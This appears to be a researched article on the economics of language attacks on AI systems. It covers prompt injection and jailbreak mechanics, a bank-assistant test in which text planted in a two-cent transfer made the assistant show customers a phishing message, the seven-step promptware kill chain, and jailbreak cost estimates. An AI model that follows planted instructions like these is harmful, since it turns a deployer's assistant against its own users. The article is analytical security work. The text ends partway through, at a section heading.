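# The economics of attacking AI systems through language rather than code

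## What is an attack through language, and what decides whether an attack pays?

In a language attack, an attacker turns an AI system against its owner by giving it text that it treats as instructions or that persuades it. The targets run on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting how a given text should continue. They include chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and agents, which can take actions such as sending messages, running code or moving money. Unlike a code exploit, which triggers a flaw in software such as a memory error, a language attack works while the program code around the model runs as its programmers intended. The software developer Simon Willison named the best-known form of language attack, prompt injection, in September 2022.

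Writing a misleading paragraph to attack an AI system usually takes less work than finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software. That difference affects who attacks, how much victims lose, how much defenders should spend and who ends up paying.

### One stream of text

In an email assistant, for example, the deployer (the organisation that builds the model into a product) writes standing instructions called the system prompt. When a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the software around the model fetches the messages. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes the next token from the whole sequence. Labels mark which part is the system prompt, which is the user's request and which is outside material, such as the emails.

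The labels determine how much authority each piece of text has. In the scheme that *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes, a system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should use a retrieved web page as information but never follow instructions in it. The companies that train models teach them this ranking by example, and no mechanism enforces it.

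Ye and colleagues measured how weakly a passage's label affects the way a model treats it. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that it could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when they were correctly labelled and 83% when they had no labels. The figure was still 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as coming from the user, so the passages' style had overridden their label. The same measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

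A code exploit works differently, because it breaks a rule the program was meant to enforce. In a buffer overflow, for instance, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for input but doesn't check the input's length. The excess spills into memory that controls what the program does next, so the machine runs the attacker's data as instructions. Programmers can enforce the rule by adding the missing check. SQL injection, an attack on databases, has an even cleaner remedy. The attack works when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which lets the visitor insert a command of their own. A parameterised query sets the command's structure before the visitor's input goes in, so the database cannot interpret that input as a command.

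David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models offer no place to put such a fix, because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas inside a model there is only ever the "next token". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL having a grammar that a parser can enforce, which natural language lacks. A confused deputy, in security engineering, is a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Most confused deputies can be repaired, but David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one.

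There is now a mathematical version of the argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must say whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

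½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. For single tokens they must overlap, since the word "send" gets the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Even a TV of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%. Untrusted text also feeds into the same computation that settles whether the model refuses a request or uses a tool, and a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding one message. From these facts Pant and colleagues proved that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee that these decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how it is encoded.

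The formula is less conclusive deeper in the network, where each token's representation has absorbed its context and where Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let an outside program decide which actions the model may take. Its standard is also lenient, because it allows the meaning of untrusted text to influence decisions, even when that text is a plausible lie. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by false pretences. Such an attack could succeed even against a model that satisfies the theorem's standard perfectly.

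The companies that sell these systems do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and Gavish (2026) says much the same for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Models have nevertheless become far harder to fool, and the success rate matters more to an attacker's profit than the lack of a guarantee.

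### Who attacks and who suffers

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its maker has trained or configured it to refuse. The user wants the result, so the harm falls mostly on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a crime that the model's answer assists. The model maker may also suffer damage to its reputation or have to pay for tighter safeguards. Universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject area, are worth more than ordinary ones because their owner can reuse them.

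Prompt injection is text from an attacker that makes an AI system act against its operator or user. In the direct form, the attacker is a user of someone else's system, and the likely victim is the operator. For example, a customer might persuade a car dealer's AI sales agent to sell a car for one dollar. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, rather than entering it directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that indirect attacks often harm the system's own user, through loss of privacy, reliable output or access to the service (NIST, 2025).

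People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. An attack can combine the two. If an attacker plants text to make a model do something it would refuse, the attacker also needs a jailbreak. Getting an email assistant to forward a message may not require one, because forwarding messages is the assistant's job.

The indirect form also reduces the attacker's work per victim, because the attacker can write one page and let the victims' own software deliver it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned source can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

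### A transfer of two cents

In April 2026 the security firm Blue41 published an authorised test it ran with bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). The attacker sends the target €0.02 and puts the attack text in the transfer's description field. When the customer later opens the banking app and asks the AI assistant for something ordinary, such as a list of recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the records, including the attacker's description, and passes them to the language model. In the test, the model followed the planted text and showed the customer a phishing message (a fraudulent request that poses as a genuine one) asking them to verify their identity again.

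Unlike an ordinary phishing email, the message came from the bank's own assistant, inside the bank's app, and could refer to the customer's real transactions. The attack needed no malware and no access to the customer's phone.

bunq already had filters in place. They caught a crude injection with high confidence and missed one written to pass for ordinary transaction data. Nobody stole anything, and after the bank had made changes the two companies confirmed together that the attack no longer worked. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that filters fall short, though the test does demonstrate that this one did. The case study does not give the share of attempts on which the assistant followed the planted text, or any estimate of how many real customers would have complied. It establishes that the attack was possible and that delivery cost two cents, and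 whether a thief would have made money depends on the missing numbers.

### The profit condition

An attacker who acts for money, and who sends the same attack to many targets, can expect

profit = n(pV − c) − F − S

| Symbol | Meaning | In an attack like the one on bunq's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of targets | Customers who receive a transfer |
| p | Chance of success against one target | The customer consults the assistant, the assistant follows the text, the customer complies and the theft goes through |
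| V | Value extracted per success, after cash-out costs | The stolen money, less what it costs to move and launder it |
| c | Marginal cost, paid again for each further target | The two cents and the work of sending them |
| F | Fixed cost, paid once to develop the attack | The time spent finding text that gets past the filters |
| S | Expected punishment | The chance of a conviction multiplied by what it would cost the attacker |

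An attack can pay only if the expected take from one target, pV, exceeds the marginal cost c. It then breaks even once n reaches (F + S) / (pV − c). Otherwise, the attacker loses money on every target, and a larger campaign loses more.

A hypothetical example shows how much the fixed cost matters. If p is 0.1%, V is $50, c is $0.02 and S is zero, each target brings in five cents on average and costs two, leaving three cents. An attacker who spent $300 on development recovers it after 10,000 targets, while one who spent $200,000 needs about 6.7 million. At a bank the size of bunq, the $300 attack would have to reach one customer in 2,000 to break even. The $200,000 attack would have to reach a third of all customers, and the bank would presumably notice long before that.

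This comparison changes only the fixed cost, but an attacker who pays $200,000 for an exploit normally also wants richer targets or better odds. With a 10% chance of taking $5,000 from each target, the attacker recovers that money after 400 targets, on average. Expensive attacks therefore suit a few valuable victims. A low fixed cost makes it worthwhile to attack people with $50 to lose.

Thin margins are also fragile. If p in the example halves to 0.05%, the margin drops from three cents to half a cent, so the $300 attack needs 60,000 targets, six times as many as before. At 0.04%, the margin is zero. A defence can therefore make the attack unprofitable without stopping every attempt. Anything that adds three cents to the cost of reaching a target would also eliminate the original margin.

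Published test results give some idea of p. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reported that on one benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. These figures cover only the model's part in p, since the customer must also act on the resulting message. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one customer in ten does. Against Opus 5, p becomes 0.02%, the expected take is one cent, and the attacker loses a cent on every target. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.31% and the attacker recovers the $300 after about 2,200 targets. The same text could therefore be profitable at one bank and lose money at another that uses a different model.

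An attack may still pay even if every attempt in testing failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. If each scenario were one independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Writing about a different trial, Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts provide no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. By the same calculation, the true rate after 6,000 failures could be up to 0.05%, slightly above the 0.04% at which the example breaks even. Both figures assume that future attackers will be no better than the testers.

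The formula treats p, V and c as constants, so it works for the first wave of an attack but poorly for later ones, when filters have improved and model makers have retrained their models. S also grows with n, because a campaign that reaches more people gives the police more evidence. The time before somebody fixes the weakness limits n as much as the number of potential victims does. For planted web pages, c is close to zero because the readers come to the attacker. The formula also leaves out people who attack for reasons other than money, including many who write jailbreaks.

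### Text for entry, code for damage

Many attacks combine text with code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay in Lawfare, describes "promptware", malicious software that begins as a prompt, and divides its attack into seven steps. First, planted text enters the model's input. A jailbreak then overcomes the model's refusals, and the text gets the model to report which data and tools it can reach. To outlast the conversation, the attack stores itself in the system's long-term memory or in a document the system will read again. It may then fetch new instructions from the internet and spread to other users or devices. Finally, it carries out the theft or fraud, or takes over a machine.

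Few attacks go through all seven steps. In their longer paper, Brodt and colleagues examine 36 published studies and incidents and find that at least 21 passed through four or more steps (the paper's introduction gives the number as 15). Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, so the count is evidence of what is feasible but only weak evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

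An attack that runs malicious code is still a language attack if it gets in through language alone. If planted text leads a coding agent to download and run a malicious program, the attacker has not exploited a flaw in the agent's code, because the software has done what its designers built it to do. The damage may still be as great as from any code exploit. Brodt and colleagues similarly exclude memory-corruption exploits from their definition of promptware because such exploits do not work through the model, even when the program they attack contains one.

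In other cases the text triggers a software flaw. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of the assistant at another bank, one the security firm itself used. Text in two one-cent transfers got the assistant to include working code in its reply, and the bank's website ran that code in the customer's logged-in session instead of displaying it as text. The website's flaw, called cross-site scripting, is a decades-old type. Payment references cannot normally carry such code, but the assistant rebuilt it from harmless-looking pieces. According to the testers, only the bank's extra authentication checks would then have protected the account from an attacker. The demonstration was not wholly remote, because the testers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own request to avoid sending the live system too many suspicious payments.

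In the profit condition, the fixed cost of a combined attack covers both parts, and p is the probability that both work. The defender can therefore stop the attack by fixing either part, but the two are not equally easy to fix. The testers reported the problem on 13 July 2026, and within two days the bank had changed its website to display the assistant's replies as plain text. This closed the software flaw, but the assistant could still mistake a payment reference for an instruction.

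## How much does an attack through language cost?

In tests from 2026, finding a working language attack cost from a few dollars to an estimated minimum of $14,200, depending on the target model and how reusable the attack had to be. These figures cover access to AI models and exclude the attacker's time and any earnings from the attack.

### What the attacker pays for

An attacker has to find a text that works, confirm that it works reliably, deliver it, and start over when somebody bans the account or patches the weakness. In the profit condition, finding and confirming the text make up most of the fixed cost, F, and delivering it is the marginal cost, c.

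The cost of confirming that an attack works is easy to overlook. A model's output is partly random, so a text that succeeded once may fail the next time. An attacker who wants one answer can stop at the first success, but one who wants to reuse the attack has to test it many more times on different requests.

Delivering an attack is usually cheap. It cost two cents per customer in the bunq test, and someone who jailbreaks a model pays only the ordinary price of a query. However, some attacks are easier to use than others. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has proposed a severity scale that grades ease of deployment, scope and the capability an attacker gains.

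Bans make each attempt more expensive. If an attacker loses an account after m attempts on average, and a new account costs a dollars, each attempt costs a/m more than the model maker's listed price. For example, if an attempt is listed at 5 cents, a new account costs $5 and a ban comes every 50 attempts, bans add 10 cents per attempt and triple the cost to 15 cents. The dollar figures below don't include this extra cost. Bans matter less for indirect prompt injection, because the victim's account runs the query, but the attacker still needs something to practise on, such as their own account at the victim's bank.

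Patches can turn the fixed cost into a recurring one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic over a reported jailbreak and lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic then restored access with a new classifier that recognises suspicious prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests, according to F5 Labs' *adversarial tales*. If the technique had worked every time before, it would now need more than 100 attempts per success, and the attacker would probably do better to look for another technique.

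Finding a jailbreak can cost nothing if an old one hasn't been patched. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every subject area.

### Spending per success

The simplest measure of an attack's price divides average spending by the success rate:

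cost per success = average spending per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs 10 cents and one in 50 works, each success costs $5. The value of a defence can be measured by dividing the cost per success with the defence by the cost without it. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) used this ratio to test their own defence, which trains a model to assess the whole conversation before each reply. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and ran seven automated jailbreak methods on 120 harmful requests each.

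The defence raised the attacker's effort per success by a factor of 3.1 against one method and 122 against another. Most of the larger increase comes from the success rate, which fell about 52-fold, from 86.7% to 1.7%. The attacker's effort per request also rose by a factor of about 2.3, and the two effects multiply. But the 1.7% rate represents only two successes in 120 requests, and one more success would have lowered the factor of 122 to about 81.

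Counting attempts alone can make a defence look weaker than it is. In a separate test with single-message attacks, the average number of attempts per request rose from 3.5 before the training to 8.0 after it. But the attacker gave up after ten attempts, and the share of requests that succeeded fell from 90.8% to 38.3%. Dividing the average number of attempts by the success rate gives 3.9 attempts per success before the training and 20.9 after it, a more than fivefold rise.

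An attacker who knows the defence can also change methods. One rival defence in the same comparison multiplied the effort needed for one attack by 31 and for another by only 1.1. The defender needs to know how much effort the easiest remaining method takes. That can't be determined from these ratios, because Miah and colleagues measured effort in turns of conversation for some methods and in repeated attempts or rounds of search for others.

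An attack spread over a longer conversation can cost less per success than a single message. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports success rates of 2.19% for single messages to Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.16% for longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates are 2.74% and 24.68%. The longer attack is therefore cheaper per success if it costs less than about five times as much as a single message on Claude Opus 4.5, or about nine times as much on GPT-5.4.

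### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, for FAR.AI) priced universal jailbreaks on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team started with 67 building blocks, taken mostly from public sources and adapted, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand, for a total of 1,500 attack variants.

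The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subject areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

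| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Testing also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the two older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Grok 4.5 was not clearly more resistant than Grok 4.3. The expert's ten universal jailbreaks for biology no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but testing found at least as many in the other four areas as it had for Grok 4.3.

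Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both approaches had their highest success rates against the same models in the same areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert doesn't seem to have found different weaknesses. The dollar figures cover only random search, so they apply to an attacker with good tools but no judgement about how to use them.

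Three automated graders classified each answer as a success or a failure. Timm and colleagues compared these classifications with human judgements of 600 answers and found that the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. The search therefore probably missed some jailbreaks, and the true averages may be lower.

A jailbreaker can choose which model to attack. If several models are capable enough for the purpose, the attack costs only as much as breaking the cheapest one, however well the others resist. An attacker using prompt injection, however, has to target whichever model the victim's bank or employer has deployed.

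### How the cost estimate works

Each average in the table is total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. At $58 each, the 63 found for Grok cost about $3,700 in total. But an attacker may need only one, and many of the 63 could be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in one subject area.

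This attacker takes variants from the pool in random order and screens each on eight requests. Those that succeed on at least half go on to a longer test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first to pass it with a success rate of at least 75%. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

The first factor, c, is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the prompt and the answer and on what the model maker charges. It means the same as the marginal cost in the profit condition, but here the attacker pays it many times during the search, before having anything to deliver.

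The term in brackets is the average number of attempts per variant. Every variant gets eight attempts, and the fraction s that pass the screen get 95 more. If a tenth pass, the average is 17.5.

N is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker must try roughly N/W variants. To find W, the team estimated each variant's chance of passing both tests from its success rate and added up the chances. They set the chance to 0 for variants that worked on half of the requests or fewer, and to 1 for those that worked on 90% or more.

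R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the successful variants have nothing distinctive in common, and it rises as they share more of their building blocks. It is meant to reflect that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate weaknesses do. R fits awkwardly with the rest of the formula, because when someone draws variants at random from a fixed pool, the average number of draws needed for a first success depends on how many successful variants the pool contains, not on how similar they are. R is easier to justify as a penalty for counting one weakness several times.

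Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of variants pass the screen, the pool of 1,000 contains 20 that would pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker would expect to spend

$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 ≈ $66

Without the screen, each variant would need all 103 attempts, and the cost would be about $386.

The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. Timm and colleagues wanted no more than a 5% chance of accepting a variant whose true success rate was only 75%, and an 80% chance of recognising one whose rate was 85%. That requires

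[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 103

attempts. The 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Halving it would roughly quadruple the number of attempts, so the price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how sure the attacker wants to be.

The next table compares the careful attacker with one who skips the screen and gives every variant the full test.

| Subject area | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
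|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Where jailbreaks were found, screening cut the cost by a factor of 5 to 11. Grok's median cost across the five areas ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, depending on the number of screening requests (0 to 30). Grok was cheaper to break at every setting, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single dollar amount.

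### Why one model has several prices

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists the cost of attacking Grok 4.5 as $58 overall and $24 for cyberattacks, but the table above lists $206 for cyberattacks.

The $58 and the $24 are both simple averages, but they use different counts of jailbreaks. Suppose a team spends $100 in each of five areas and finds ten jailbreaks, all of which work in every area. The overall average is $500 divided by ten, or $50. Within each area, the team has spent $100 and has ten working jailbreaks, so the average is $10. The overall count includes each jailbreak only once, while the separate counts include it in every area where it works, which lowers the average cost within each area.

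The $206 figure is the estimated cost of a first jailbreak in one area, including the 103-request test, with unreliable variants discounted and the penalty for near-duplicates applied. It is the better budget figure for an attacker who wants a single dependable jailbreak for cyberattacks, while the $24 figure is better suited to someone collecting many.

The $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The announcement describes it as enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, from either the random or the expert variants.

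### What the $14,200 floor means

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replaced W with 3.0, which is −ln(0.05). If a pool of this size contained three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The team is therefore 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists among these combinations, a random search for it would cost at least $14,200. The 2.3% limit for browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 comes from the same reasoning.

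The actual cost could be far higher, or there may be nothing to find. The figure is also the same for every combination of model and area where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which is safest.

The floor also doesn't apply to other ways of searching. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. A skilled attacker with an adaptive method might break Claude Fable 5 for less than $14,200, but the leaderboard provides no evidence either way.

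### The price of a prompt injection

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to resist prompt injection by ignoring instructions in outside material. They used training examples that an automated search had made as persuasive as it could. They then attacked the model with a different automated search in 80 test cases. Each case paired an ordinary task for an agent with something an attacker wanted the agent to do, and the search could make up to 800 tries.

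Successful attacks cost $5.92 on average before the defensive training and $34.90 after it. The medians were $2.56 and $13.20, so a few long searches pull both averages up. The average cost rose because the average number of tries roughly doubled, from 109 to 227, and the price of each try roughly tripled, from about 5 cents to 15.

These averages leave out failed searches, which became far more common after the training. The attacker's success rate fell from about 80% to 8.8%, or seven cases out of 80. The $34.90 average therefore covers only seven searches, and it is much less than an attacker would pay per success, because the attacker also has to pay for the 73 searches that failed. If each of those used all 800 tries at 15 cents, it cost about $120, which brings the total to roughly $1,300 per success. Before the training, the same calculation gives less than $20. On this rough estimate,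 the training raised the attacker's cost more than 70-fold, compared with about sixfold in the published averages.

At the three-cent margin in the earlier bank example, an attacker would need fewer than 700 targets to recover $20 and more than 43,000 to recover $1,300. This assumes that one text works on every customer, which the experiment didn't test. Chen and colleagues searched for a separate text for each case and gave the attacker the user's task and the surrounding data. They acknowledge that a real attacker may not have all of that information.

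The attacker's choice of model may affect the cost of an attack as much as the defence does. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a comparatively expensive model, to write the attacks. Chen and colleagues have also released a version that uses cheaper models. It can run all 80 cases for less than $200 even if every search fails, or at most $2.50 per case, compared with about $120 for a failed search in the main experiment. If the cheaper version found the same seven attacks, each would cost less than $29. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help construct such attacks, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and GLM-5.3 still agree to help.

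The same kind of search, with the same limit of 800 tries, succeeded in 90% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. If every case cost the same to attack, a success against GPT-5.5 would cost about eight times as much. The real gap is probably wider, because a search stops when it succeeds, so more of the searches against Gemini would end early and cost less.

### Newer models, and prices in hours

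Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes models released since FAR.AI's tests in July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, estimates the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its estimates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts per success in chemistry on the Google model and about 71 on the OpenAI one. At a hypothetical 10 cents per attempt, a single success would cost $1.75 on the Google model and $7.14 on the OpenAI one. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's $58 or $278, which are for universal jailbreaks that have to work on three-quarters of the requests in their area.

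Grok may have become much harder to break. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 on its security index, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now lists a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, at 93.31, slightly above Claude Opus 5. F5 sells security products for AI systems, and its index uses different tests from FAR.AI's, so the scores can't be converted into dollars. They suggest, though, that $58 is a poor estimate of the price of breaking the newest Grok.

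Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have measured how long universal jailbreaks take. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that raises the cost from about $17 to $700. The institute's testers succeeded against every system they tried, though these were not necessarily the systems on which FAR.AI found nothing.

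### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's figures exclude labour. Seven hours of work at $100 an hour would cost $700, more than the $278 in model fees for an average jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven people contributed to the project's technical work, but Timm and colleagues say their estimates assume an attacker who already has the finished toolkit. For attackers without it, they offer the figures as a comparison between models, not as an absolute price.

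How much this omission matters depends on the attacker. Building such a toolkit would take skilled people a long time, but they could reuse it on every new model, so the cost per jailbreak would fall. An amateur might not need one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the building blocks of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. It also warns that the dollar figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". The market price of a code exploit covers the seller's labour and profit, so comparing it directly with $58 would exaggerate the difference.

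The figures also don't measure whether the attacker gets what they ultimately want. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent took the malicious action in a simulated workplace, where no money moved. At a real bank, a payment limit or a suspicious customer might still stop the theft. FAR.AI's graders checked that an answer was specific, relevant and compliant, but not that it was correct. An earlier study found that jailbroken models give worse answers, which would make a jailbreak less useful. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so an attacker who jailbreaks a leading model may get answers of nearly full quality.

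## How much does a code exploit cost, and is the difference shrinking?

Brokers offer millions of dollars for an exploit that breaks into a phone, but most attackers who want a company's data have never needed one that expensive. By June 2026, an AI model could turn a published Windows patch into a working exploit for about $2,000.

### What a broker's offer means

Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. The most expensive are zero-days, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, up from $3 million in 2019, according to 9to5Mac. Over that period, phones became harder to break into, and Apple and Google became quicker at fixing flaws.

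In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero had already raised its top offer for iPhone and Android exploits from $200,000 to $20 million. As SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* explains, one flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone, so the offer is for a full chain of exploits that together defeat every layer of protection. The price may also include a premium for risk, since sanctions deter many researchers from selling to a Russian company.

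These offers are maximum prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks types of price evidence by reliability, placing brokers' public offers sixth and counting only the top four as confirmed sales. Brokers have historically paid 30–70% of their advertised maximum, which would be $2.1–4.9 million for Crowdfense's $7 million offer. Middlemen also take a share, which two former brokers cited in *What Is a Bug Worth?* put at about 15–17%.

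Some exploits never sell. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) points out that customers can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and that it may lose its value while the seller waits. Published prices can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive said its rivals were probably paying more than they advertised.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an exploit's price as depending on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the availability of substitutes. Production cost limits the supply but doesn't set the price, so what an exploit cost to make can't be inferred from what it sells for.

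Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of the security firm XBOW estimates that, before AI, a team of four needed about six to nine months to build a full exploit chain for Google's Chrome browser, or two to three years of one person's work (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*, 2026). At a hypothetical $250,000 a year, the labour would cost roughly $500,000–750,000. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain, and the difference has to cover failed projects and the seller's profit.

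### The software around an AI assistant

An iPhone exploit gives an attacker access to one person's phone. A company's AI assistant runs on servers behind a firewall and draws on databases, email and shared documents. Exploits for that kind of software are much cheaper than iPhone exploits, as the Crowdfense price list in TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* shows.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer | What the exploit could give someone after the assistant's data |
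|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no click by the victim | $5–7 million | One employee's or customer's phone |
| Apache, Microsoft IIS or WordPress | $500,000 | The web server through which customers reach the assistant |
| VMware ESXi or Hyper-V | $500,000 | Other systems on the same physical machine |
| Microsoft Exchange, SharePoint or SAP | $250,000 | Email, documents or business records that the assistant searches |
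| Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix devices | $100,000 | A way into the company's network |
| Windows or Linux, for a user already on the machine | $100,000 | Full control of that machine |
| Home routers from D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear | $50,000 | A home or small-office network |

An exploit for a firewall or another device at the edge of a network costs at most a fiftieth as much as an iPhone exploit, although it may give an attacker access to a whole company. TrendAI, which runs a programme that buys flaws and reports them to the software's makers, considers these exploits badly underpriced and notes that attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. A $100,000 exploit used against 200 victims would cost $500 per victim.

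Criminals may pay less than governments do. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records an exploit for FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, listed on a forum for $30,000. That is an asking price, which the seller has a reason to exaggerate, just as a broker has a reason to exaggerate an offer.

### Known flaws and stolen passwords

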